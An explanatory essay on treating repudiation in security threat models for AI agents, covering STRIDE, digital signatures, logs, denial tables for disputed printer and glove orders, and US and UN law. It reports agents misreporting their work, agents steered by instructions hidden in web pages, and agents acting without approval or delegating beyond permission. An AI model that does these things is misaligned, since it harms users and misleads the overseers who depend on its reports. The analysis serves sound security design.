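# Whether a security threat model for AI agents should cover repudiation

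## What repudiation means, and how a threat model sets its scope

Repudiation occurs when someone involved in an action denies having performed, authorised or received it. A bank customer might claim that someone else made a transfer, or a supplier might claim that a cancellation never arrived. Security engineers have treated such denials as a threat to computer systems since at least the 1990s. They counter them with non-repudiation, the property that anyone harmed by a false denial can refute it with evidence a third party can check. Anyone drawing up a threat model for an AI agent has to decide whether to include repudiation.

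An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, a mail account or a payment interface. Suppose a woman asks an agent to order a printer for less than €200. She is the user, the person the agent acts for. The company that runs the agent is the operator, and it usually holds the agent's logs and keys. The model may well come from another company, the provider. The shop is the counterparty. In other tasks, the counterparty could be a bank or another company's agent.

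If an AI agent orders a €900 printer and the user says she never asked for it, she may be lying. She may also be right, because the model misread her or because the agent followed instructions planted in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Repudiation therefore has to cover true denials as well as false ones. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it both as a denial of having taken part and as a threat in which someone deceives another by falsely denying responsibility for an act. An engineer who considers only false denials will collect evidence that could be used against the user and may overlook evidence that would clear her.

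### What the author of a threat model promises

A threat model is a structured account of a system, what can go wrong with it and what its makers will do about that. Its scope is the set of parts, parties and kinds of threat that the author commits to examining. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a manual for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) say that a threat model should identify the threats of concern and explicitly rule others out of scope. Their own model of the internet does both. They assume that the computers at either end of an exchange have not been compromised, and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the line between them and can read, remove, alter or forge anything on it. A protocol designer who accepts this model must defend against forged packets but need not fully defend against a hacked laptop, although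 Rescorla and Korver point out that good design can still limit the damage.

Putting a threat in scope commits the author to deciding how to handle it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) has the team check every part of the system for each kind of threat and requires them to mitigate any that apply. The team can mitigate a threat without eliminating it. Shirey lists four ways to deal with a risk: remove it, shift it to someone else (by buying insurance, say), limit the loss, or accept the loss.

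A threat model's author should also justify leaving a threat out. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) conceded that it is often reasonable not to address denial of service, but they told Microsoft's product teams to identify and justify every such case. A threat model that never mentions repudiation doesn't meet that standard, because its readers cannot tell whether the author considered the threat and dismissed it or didn't think of it. Exclusions can also become outdated. Arkko and Farrell later drafted additions to the 2003 internet threat model and revisited what it had placed in and out of scope.

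### STRIDE

Kohnfelder and Garg's paper, dated 1 April 1999, is also the origin of STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that many security teams use as a checklist. According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper ran in an internal Microsoft journal called *Interface* and was not publicly available for more than a decade. Each threat on the list is the failure of a property that a system should have.

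| Threat | What happens | Property it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another user or machine | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees data not meant for them | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | Availability |
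| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | Authorisation |

The R in STRIDE originally stood for "Repudiability", which Kohnfelder and Garg used to cover more than denial. They described users who do something illegal "without the ability to be traced", and also users who can deny a wrongdoing "without any way to prove otherwise". Only one of their three examples contains a denial: a malicious user denies having sent a message, and the system had never required signatures. The other two are break-in attempts that nobody logged and file deletions that nobody audited. The category has therefore included two different problems from the beginning, and a threat modeller can mark it as addressed after solving only one of them.

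Early on, they considered all software susceptible to repudiation except perhaps desktop applications, which typically rely on the operating system to record who did what. That is a good reason to exclude repudiation if the operating system does keep that record. Builders of agents that run on another company's platform may want to make the same argument, and they should check that the platform keeps such a record.

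The six categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that the list is not a rigorous classification, because an attacker who gains extra privileges may go on to tamper with data. The overlap is especially strong for repudiation, since Kohnfelder and Garg name both spoofing and log tampering as routes to it. But defending against both would not settle the printer dispute, in which the woman logged in under her own name, nobody touched the log, and she still denies having authorised this purchase.

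### Which parts of a diagram to check

To apply the list, a team draws a data-flow diagram, a sketch of the system's parts and of the data that moves between them, and goes through it part by part. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, calls the technique "STRIDE per element" and considers it usable by non-experts; Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) was a teaching aid for the step from diagram to threats. For the printer order, the operator's diagram might look like this:

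```
[User] ---request---> (Agent) ---order---> [Shop]
                       |   |
                prompt |   | entry
                       v   v
       [Provider's model]  {Action log}
```

Square brackets mark external entities, meaning anything outside the operator's control. Round brackets mark processes, braces mark data stores, and arrows mark data flows. Microsoft's training page *Repudiation* lists processes, external entities and data stores as the elements at risk, along with interactions between a process and any of these three. A data flow is not an element at risk in its own right, which makes sense because any denial would come from the parties at its two ends.

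On this diagram, the user may deny making the request, the shop may deny receiving the order, and the provider may deny that its model chose the €900 printer. Someone who altered the log may deny doing so. The operator has no box of its own, so a modeller who works for it can easily overlook what it might deny about the agent and the log, the two parts it runs. Microsoft suggests asking, "Can I tie every action to an identity?" For an agent, it is often unclear which identity that should be, because the same order could be traced to the agent's key, the operator's account or the user's login.

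### What non-repudiation requires

Being sure of something doesn't mean you can prove it to others. Suppose the operator and the shop share a secret code, and the operator uses it to stamp each order. The shop can be certain that an order is genuine, since only the two of them hold the code and the shop knows it didn't stamp the order itself. A judge knows only that one of them did. Rescorla and Korver use the word "non-repudiation" only for the ability to prove such a fact to a third party. They say this is difficult because one side wants to prove what the other wants to deny.

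A digital signature closes this gap. It relies on a hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short value. Nobody can feasibly find other data with the same value. Shirey explains the scheme with RSA, a signature method from 1977. The signer picks two large primes *p* and *q*, publishes *n* = *pq* and a number *e*, and keeps secret a number *d* for which *ed* − 1 is a multiple of (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). To sign a message *m*, the signer computes its hash *v* = *h*(*m*) and then the signature *s* = *v*^*d* mod *n*. The recipient computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which gives back *v*, and compares this with a fresh hash of the message that arrived. If the two match, nobody has changed the message since the holder of *d* signed it. A judge can repeat the check with public numbers alone, and the recipient, who lacks *d*, could not have produced the signature.

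The judge learns that a certain key signed. This is key-holder non-repudiation, and NIST's *non-repudiation*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it in those terms: a third party can verify that data came from an entity in possession of the private key. The same entry also gives a much stronger definition, protection against an individual who falsely denies having performed an action. Shirey separates "technical" non-repudiation, the assurance that a particular private key made the signature, from "legal" non-repudiation, which concerns how well one can establish who possessed or controlled that key. Intent non-repudiation goes further still and requires proof that a person understood and intended the particular effect. In the printer case the key probably sits on the operator's server, so a valid signature on the order proves nothing about what the woman wanted.

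The classical standards concentrate on evidence. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1997), a framework that the International Telecommunication Union also publishes as Recommendation X.813, sets the goal of collecting, maintaining, making available and validating "irrefutable evidence" about a claimed event or action to resolve disputes. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), a standard on the cryptographic mechanisms, states nearly the same goal without "irrefutable" and excludes the arbitration of disputes from its scope. This narrower aim seems right, since an adjudicator decides what evidence is worth. American government practice still uses the stronger wording. Tenable's *NIST macOS Monterey All Profiles v1.0.0*, a configuration checklist, reproduces a control that requires irrefutable evidence that an individual "(or process acting on behalf of an individual)"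 performed certain actions. An AI agent easily counts as such a process, but the control does not address whether the individual asked for what the process did.

In their 1997 framework, ISO/IEC give "invoking a remote operation" as an example of an action, which is close to a description of an agent's tool call. They also warn that nobody can resolve a dispute unless someone recorded the evidence beforehand. Shirey divides the process into six phases: a party requests evidence before the action; a process generates it when the action occurs; the evidence passes to the requester or a third party; its holder tests it; someone retains it; and, only if a denial follows, someone presents it to settle the dispute. The first five phases come before the dispute, so a team that leaves repudiation out of its threat model can't reverse that decision for actions already taken.

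Proof of origin protects the recipient of a message, and proof of receipt protects the sender. *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols* (Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou, 2002) uses the standard example in which Alice sends Bob a message. Bob needs evidence that it came from her, and Alice needs evidence that he received it. When an agent places an order with a shop, the shop wants proof of the order's origin. If the agent later cancels, its operator wants proof that the shop received the cancellation. A system can supply one kind of proof without the other, so Shirey advises against definitions that combine them.

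Supplying both proof of origin and proof of receipt raises a problem of timing. If Alice sends her message with proof of origin attached, Bob can keep it and never return a receipt. Zhou and Gollman (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, required that neither side gain an advantage over the other, and met this requirement with a trusted third party whose involvement they tried to keep small.

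Much of the evidence about an agent will be simpler than a signature, such as a log, which is a running record of events. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999) requires each log entry to include at least the name of the user or agent, the time, the type of event, and whether it succeeded. A plain log is only as trustworthy as the party that keeps it, so a dispute may depend on whether there is an independent record, meaning one kept by someone whom the party under examination does not control. It may also depend on completeness, which means that no action that must be recorded can take effect without leaving a record.

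### Untraceability and accountability

Repudiation is related to untraceability but distinct from it. For example, an agent deletes a folder on a company server to which three employees and two agents had access. If the server keeps no record of deletions, the problem is untraceability, because nobody knows whom to ask and so nobody has denied anything. The problem is repudiation if the log ties the deletion to one employee's agent and she denies having asked for it.

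Even if the operator admits that its agent deleted the folder, and every record agrees, the files may stay lost and the loss uncompensated because no contract or rule obliges anyone to restore them or pay for the loss. This situation lacks accountability, the arrangement by which an identified party must answer for an action. ISO/IEC write that evidence establishes accountability, but this is true only in the narrow sense that evidence shows who was responsible for an event. The obligation to answer for the event must come from another source, such as a contract or rule.

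### The mobile agents of the 1990s

A threat model for agents included repudiation long before language models could use tools. Jansen and Karygiannis wrote it for NIST in October 1999, six months after the Microsoft paper. It covered mobile agents, which are programs that suspend themselves on one computer, move to another with their code and data, and resume work there. Their definition of a software agent would still work today. They described a program that can exercise a person's or organisation's authority, work autonomously toward a goal, and deal with other agents, for instance by negotiating contracts or bidding at auctions.

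Jansen and Karygiannis define repudiation as occurring when an agent that took part in a transaction or communication "later claims that the transaction or communication never took place." The cause may be deliberate or accidental, and they mention lost documents, forged documents and misunderstandings as everyday parallels. In their view, the platform, the computing environment in which the agents run, cannot stop an agent from denying a transaction and can only ensure that there is strong enough evidence to settle the disagreement. They hoped that such evidence would also deter false denials by agents that value their reputation, which presupposes that an agent has a lasting identity to which a reputation can attach.

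The NIST guide also describes two problems with record-keeping. An agent that moves between systems leaves records in several logs, and these are hard to put in order without a common notion of time. If policy requires services to shut down when the log is full, an attacker can also take the system offline by flooding the log with events. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018, saying that the technology had become significantly more complex.

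The 1999 guide sorts threats by attacker and victim: agent against platform, platform against agent, agent against agent, and outsiders against the platform. It lists repudiation only under agent against agent, although elsewhere it describes a malicious platform that interferes with a deal between two organisations' agents and doctors the audit trail so that each organisation blames the other. The repudiation entry also omits the person who sent the agent out. The platform's nearest modern counterpart is the operator, so a modeller who copied the list unchanged would overlook denials by both the operator and the user.

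## Listing who could deny what an agent did

A modeller can avoid that oversight by writing down what each party might deny, preferably in plain sentences, before thinking about defences. Microsoft explains repudiation in a training table with remarks such as "I didn't send that email" and "I didn't modify that file". An agent brings in more parties, and they can disagree about more than whether something happened, so the list becomes a table.

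The first four columns below follow a definition in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), which extends a proposal about research records to agents. Under that definition, a checker must be able to detect when anyone later denies that an action occurred, denies which agent performed it, misstates its inputs or outputs, or changes its place in the sequence. The definition doesn't cover permission or purpose. AP2, an open protocol for payments by agents, raises questions about both: what proves that the user authorized the agent to make a particular purchase, and how a merchant can be certain that the request reflects what the user wanted. Permission and purpose need separate columns because someone can concede one and contest the other. For example, a buyer might agree that her agent was allowed to spend €900 but say that she wanted the €190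 printer.

For the woman who asked for a printer under €200 and got one for €900, the table might look like this:

| Party | It happened | Who did it | Content | Order | Authorised | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | "I never asked for a printer." | "Someone else was using my account." | "I said under €200." | "I cancelled before it paid." | "It could look, but not buy." | "I didn't want that model." |
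| Operator | "Our agent placed no order." | "Someone stole our key." | "Our agent ordered the €190 printer." | "She didn't cancel until after it paid." | "We don't let agents spend €900." | "We never meant it to buy without asking." |
| Provider | "No request reached our model." | "Another company's model chose it." | "Our model's answer named the €190 printer." | — | "Our terms forbid unattended purchases." | — |
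| Counterparty (the shop) | "No cancellation reached us." | "Our sales bot promised that refund, not us." | "We never offered it at €190." | "We shipped before you cancelled." | "The bot had no authority to give discounts." | "The €190 price was a mistake." |
| Agent's own account | "I have not bought anything." | "A sub-agent placed the order." | "I ordered a printer under €200." | "I checked the price before I paid." | "You approved this purchase." | — |

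The "It happened" column includes receipt, since a shop that says it never received a cancellation is denying an event at its own end. *Repudiation (STRIDE)*, a guide for threat modellers from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, tells teams to make sure that a recipient cannot successfully deny receiving information. However, it labels a denial of receipt by the team's own application a false positive. That may be reasonable for in-house software, where no one outside the team would dispute the denial. It is a poor rule for an agent's operator, because everyone else would need the operator's logs to contradict it.

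Three cells are empty. The provider usually has no view on the order of events at the shop and had no purpose of its own in buying a printer. An agent can produce a sentence about what it intended, but this is weak evidence.

### Disowning the agent

A party can admit what happened and still refuse responsibility for it. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) call it "liability evasion" when a human owner does not accept responsibility for what an agent did, and they list it as the repudiation threat in a STRIDE model of autonomous agents. Air Canada made a similar argument about its customer chatbot. Ordinary usage supports this broad reading of "repudiation", since O'Reilly's *Repudiation and Proof*, a book chapter on the threat, includes refusing to honour an agreement or a debt among the meanings of "repudiate".

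For a threat modeller, though, liability evasion covers two different claims. An owner who says "That isn't my agent" is making a factual claim that evidence can refute. Ramil and colleagues propose that owners sign a statement of ownership, which a blockchain then preserves, so that no owner can deny the link after a catastrophic trade. An owner may instead admit the link but deny owing anything, which no record can refute because it is a claim about obligation. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their system can show who is liable but cannot compel anyone to pay beyond collateral locked up in advance.

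Even "show who is liable" seems too strong, because a signed link shows only who owned the agent. The owner may admit ownership but argue that the agent exceeded its permissions or that someone else manipulated it. The first statement therefore belongs in the "Who did it" column, and the second is a problem of accountability. Ramil and colleagues also consider only the owner's denial, but an operator could disown an agent just as easily by saying that the customer had configured it.

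### The agent's own account

An agent's report of its work is often the first thing people consult when something goes wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such reports with what the agents had done. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, for 1,140 runs in all, with instructions that did not encourage the agents to mislead anyone. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap.

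These percentages come from file reviews, so they don't carry over to purchases. Most of the false reports also claimed work the agent had not done, rather than denying something it had done. These reports still belong in the table because a false "I read every file" hides an omission, much as a false "I sent nothing" hides an act.

A report can also mislead even when every step in it took place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. The request concerned a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded the work to a new branch of the main project. A log of the agent's steps would have confirmed its report, and the contributor would still have been right to say that the job wasn't done. It is safer to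 treat the agent's account as one more party's claim, and to use evidence from elsewhere to settle the other parties' claims.

### True and false denials

Microsoft defines repudiation as taking an action and claiming otherwise, "with or without malicious intent". This includes honest mistakes, such as a customer denying a subscription they have forgotten, but it covers only false denials. O'Reilly says the claim "may or may not be true", which suits agents better.

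Suppose the woman's agent, while comparing printers, opened a page with hidden instructions for shopping agents to buy the €900 model, and it bought one. She says, "I didn't order that." Her statement is false if she means that no order went out or that her agent didn't place it. It is true if she means that she didn't authorise or intend the purchase, since she had only authorised one under €200. Each cell of the table is therefore a separate claim that can be true or false. A complaint form with one box for "customer denies transaction" wouldn't record which claim she is making, and the case depends on that.

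A threat model needs to cover both false and true denials because the attacker and the victim differ between them. When a customer lies about an order, she is the attacker and the shop needs protection. When hidden text hijacks her agent, whoever planted the text is the attacker and she needs protection. If her agent misread her instructions, there is no attacker, but she can still truthfully deny having asked for what it did.

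A record of her login, the order and the time would look the same in all these cases, so to tell them apart, an adjudicator would need her instruction and the text the agent read before it ordered. The shop could also need that text. Once people know that prompt injection happens, a dishonest customer can falsely blame it for an order, and the shop can rebut her only if someone kept the pages her agent read.

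Lawyers had a similar argument about digital signatures. McCullagh and Caelli (*Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, 2000) pointed out that the law lets people disown a paper signature if it was forged or if someone obtained it improperly. They objected to technical definitions of non-repudiation that removed this right, since a malicious program could steal a private key and sign with it. Prompt injection looks more like the improperly obtained signature, because a stranger induces the agent to use genuine credentials.

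### What agents change

People disputed orders long before agents existed. What agents do is make certain cells much harder to settle, beginning with "Who did it".

When the woman shops for herself, an order under her login comes either from her or from someone who has got hold of her password. If she lends the login to an agent, the order could also come from the agent, and the shop sees the same name in each case. According to AP2, today's payment systems base authentication, authorisation and liability on a person dealing directly with a trusted interface. That assumption has already failed at least once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. The user's bank might reasonably have seen nothing unusual.

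Agents also hand work to other agents. When Smyth and colleagues left the choice open, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated to sub-agents in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74. Each hand-over adds someone who can claim to have only passed on what they received. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional case, set in 2030, in which a householder lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's access point. Afterwards, a mapping service claims that its agents only relayed data, the main assistants insist that they stayed within the householder's parameters, the cheapest sub-agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

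The story is fictional, but each of its elements is plausible. An agent can exceed what the user allowed by delegating. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from the discussion site Reddit. In 42 of them (0.6%), an agent had created unnecessary sub-agents or given them excessive permissions, though this share of complaints doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that when agents belong to different companies, failures can arise that no single company's controls can address. The rules for such chains are unfinished. For example, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another outside its scope. The table therefore needs a row for each outside company whose agent takes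 part.

Rerunning an agent with the same input is a poor way to settle an argument about what it did, although this is a natural approach for other software. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, and scored the similarity between runs from 0 to 1. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87. The details they passed to those tools, such as names, dates and quantities, were less consistent, at 0.69, and this score fell to 0.52 when the requests were deliberately vague.

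The second scale divides the number of details that two runs share by the number of distinct details across both. Suppose each run names a supplier, a product and a quantity, and the runs differ only in ordering 40 or 400. They share two of four distinct details, so they score 0.5. They would also score 0.5 if they differed only in writing "gloves" or "Gloves". Yagubyan's study shows that a second run that orders 40 can't prove that the first one did. It isn't evidence that agents often order wrong quantities, because most of the variation it found was harmless, like the change in capitalization, and had no significant relationship with whether the agent got the task right. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

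Yagubyan's simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same query, but real shops change their prices and pages. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in what tools return can lead an agent to take different steps, even if its developers have removed the randomness from the model's choice of words. Settling a dispute over content therefore depends on what someone recorded at the time.

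The gap between an instruction and the action that follows affects the last two columns most. Mittal and colleagues observe that people give loose instructions, such as "fix a piece of code", so the agent interprets the task, chooses the steps and decides what to report back. Of the complaints they collected, 498 (7.5%) were about an agent acting outside the task, and another 276 (4.2%) were about an agent taking a consequential step without asking.

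*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal about liability for harm, discusses a more serious example. Someone gave an agent a broad aim. The agent allegedly responded to criticism with a personal attack on the critic, and it published the attack without human review. The person who set the agent running could truthfully say, "I never told it to write that," and the critic could also truthfully reply that this person let it publish unsupervised. Under the proposal, the person's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

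*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this distance the "intent gap" and argues that more cryptography cannot close it, because a signed delegation shows only that a key was used to grant authority. It describes two ways to close the gap: a person approves each consequential action, or a formal proof shows that the action falls within the original instruction. Approval seems far more practical for everyday requests, although the approval is itself a new event that someone can deny.

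### A disputed order for gloves

A cleaning company uses a purchasing agent that a software firm runs on another company's model. The cleaning company has set a limit of £5,000 per order. Its purchasing manager asks the agent to reorder 40 cases of gloves at £46 a case, which comes to £1,840. The agent orders 400 cases, for £18,400, and the supplier ships them. The agent's closing message to the manager reads, "Done. I reordered the gloves as you asked."

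The manager, who is the user, says she asked for 40 cases and never approved more. She adds that the agent had no permission to spend over £5,000 and that her company had told its suppliers about the limit. The software firm, as operator, agrees that she first asked for 40, but says its agent then showed her an order for 400, warned her that it exceeded the limit, and placed it only after she approved it. The supplier says a valid order for 400 cases arrived from the company's account and nobody had ever mentioned a limit.

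All three agree that the cleaning company's agent placed an order for 400 cases at £46. They disagree about these cells:

| Cell | Denial | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| User, it happened | "I never approved 400 cases." | Operator |
| User, authorised | "It couldn't spend more than £5,000." | Operator, who says she made an exception |
| User, intended | "I wanted 40." | Operator, who points to the approval |
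| Operator, it happened | "Our agent didn't skip the approval step." | User |
| Counterparty, it happened | "Nobody told us about a limit." | User |
| Agent's own account, content | "I reordered the gloves as you asked." | User |

The manager denies approving the order and the operator denies skipping the approval, but they can't both be right. If there was no approval, the operator's denial is false, and the extra 360 cases may have come from a misreading by the model or from text planted on a catalogue page. The provider would then become a party to the dispute as soon as the operator blamed the model. If the manager did approve the order, she may be lying, or she may have clicked through the warning without noticing the extra zero. In that last case her denial is mistaken, though she did want only 40 cases.

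Nobody has yet disputed the sequence of events, but someone would if the operator's log showed an approval one minute after the order went out.

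## Finding out who bears the loss when an action is denied

The table of denials shows what people may dispute, but it doesn't show which disputes are worth preparing for. To rate a denial, a modeller can work out who would bear the loss, and how much, if the denial were true and if it were false. The amount that moves from one party to another is a good measure of severity, so a denial hardly matters if the same party loses the same amount either way. The modeller should then find out who has to prove the disputed point, since that party loses the dispute whenever the evidence is missing.

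In the glove dispute, the loss is the price of the 360 extra cases, £16,560. If the manager approved them, her company has to pay. If the agent skipped the approval step, the company can try to recover the money from the software firm, but their contract may limit how much. If it caps liability at £3,000, denying that the agent skipped the step could save the firm at most that amount. The supplier's denial may be worth far more, even though the missing approval is the more obvious grievance. If the supplier knew about the £5,000 limit, it might have to take back all 360 cases, so claiming "Nobody told us about a limit" could protect the whole £16,560.

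### Attributing an agent's act to a person

American law dealt with purchases by software long before language models could make them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its section 14, which the Massachusetts Legislature enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. If this law applied to the €900 printer, the woman couldn't escape the purchase merely by showing that no human had decided on it.

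Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, so its acts are those of the person using it. One of their examples is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives stock data within particular parameters. An AI agent fits this example less well when it exceeds its parameters, which is when disputes tend to arise. Even when section 9 attributes a record to a person, they can still show forgery or some other reason why it shouldn't bind them.

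Section 10 covers changes and errors in messages between the parties. In the drafters' example, which is close to the glove order, a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes it to 1,000. If the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the change, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the consequences. Under such a rule, the cleaning company could refuse the extra gloves if it had followed an agreed procedure and the supplier had skipped a promised phone call about large orders. Without an agreed procedure, the general law of mistake applies.

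The same section lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule covers a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's ordering bot, but not one whose own agent makes the same mistake, because the drafters classed that as a system error.

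If a recipient denies receiving a message, section 15 applies. Under it, a message counts as received once it enters a system the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if nobody sees it. A shop therefore can't defeat a cancellation by saying that nobody read it, but it can still claim that the cancellation never arrived. An automatic acknowledgment would disprove that claim, but it wouldn't prove that the content received matched the content sent. The drafters left open how a sender proves the time of receipt.

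The more recent Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 and published with a guide, was written with AI in mind (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's acts. If they haven't, an act is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, and an unexpected outcome isn't by itself a reason to deny that attribution. To identify that person, a judge may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. For the gloves, that person would probably be the cleaning company, which could still bring a separate claim against the software firm.

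Article 7 stops people from blaming the software. UNCITRAL distinguishes this from liability and from authentication, which concerns whether a particular person sent a message. Article 7 does not settle a user's claim that someone else was using their account.

Article 8, which is optional for countries that adopt the Model Law, could stop the glove supplier from relying on the order. It prevents a party from relying on an automated act if the other side could not reasonably have expected the act and the relying party knew or should have known that the other side didn't expect it. The cleaning company would fail the first condition if its manager had approved the order. If she hadn't, an order ten times the size she requested might well meet it. Years of orders for 40 cases might be enough to meet the second condition, even if nobody had mentioned a limit. The guide extends Article 8 to errors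 caused by third-party interference, which should include prompt injection. UNCITRAL left the burden of proof to other laws.

Businesses can partly decide by contract who bears the loss. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

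### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within days, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference between the full and reduced fares.

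Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity theory was therefore Rivers's interpretation of a vaguer argument, though later accounts often attribute it to Air Canada.

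Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and awarded C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The ruling is not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out, but it is still a useful indication of how an adjudicator will react when an operator denies responsibility for its software.

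Evidence mattered as much as law in this case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading. The airline's defence based on contract terms failed because it never produced those terms. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight before taxes and charges.

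Without the screenshot, Air Canada might have held the only record of the conversation. Missing records hurt an operator only after the other side has shown that there is a case to answer. A modeller who works for the operator still has a reason to recommend keeping records, because Air Canada lost money by producing so few.

### Who must prove that a payment was authorised

The U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section, part of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, requires the bank to prove that a disputed electronic transfer was authorised. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer can lose at most $50, but the limit rises to $500 if they wait more than two business days after learning that their card was lost or stolen. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that the bank can't impose a larger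 share because the consumer was careless, for example by writing a PIN on the card. Consumers who ignore their bank statement for over 60 days can lose more, but only on later transfers that the bank shows an earlier report would have prevented.

The definition of "unauthorised" takes away much of the protection that these limits appear to give a user whose agent goes wrong. Regulation E, which implements the Act, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. As BankersOnline's *Part 1005* shows, the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the regulator's official interpretation, applies this exclusion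 even when a relative or colleague goes beyond what the consumer allowed, so the consumer bears the whole loss.

Lawyers and industry groups disagree about how clearly this covers AI agents. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, takes the view that a consumer who gives an agent their credentials has presumptively authorised its payments, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) finds no clear framework for cases where an agent orders the wrong item or quantity. The CBA, a trade group for American banks, also considers it uncertain how this applies to agents.

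One source of doubt is that the exclusion refers to a "person" who received access, and an agent isn't a person. This may not matter for ordinary mistakes. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the transfer and it isn't unauthorised. If the person who received access is the company running the agent, the exclusion applies. Goodwin's conclusion seems right on either reading.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. Under the official interpretation, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the means of access from the consumer through fraud or robbery. Someone who plants text in a web page steers an agent that already has the card number or password, without ever obtaining it. The consumer could argue that a stranger initiated the payment without authority. The bank could reply that she gave the agent access, and that she benefited if she has the printer.

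Suppose that the printer cost $900, that the order went through on a US debit card, and that the woman reported it the next day:

| What happened | Likely treatment | Most she can lose under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole her card and used it | Unauthorised | $50 |
| Her agent misread her request | Authorised | $900 |
| Hidden text steered her agent | Unsettled | $50 or $900 |
| She ordered it herself and is lying | Authorised | $900 |

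Liability differs by $850 between a theft and a misreading, yet the bank's own records may look the same in both cases. The agent's operator has most of the evidence that would distinguish them, but the bank carries the burden of proof. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly underwrite agents' mistakes. The consumer can also end an agent's authority by notifying the bank, so the parties may later dispute when that notice was given.

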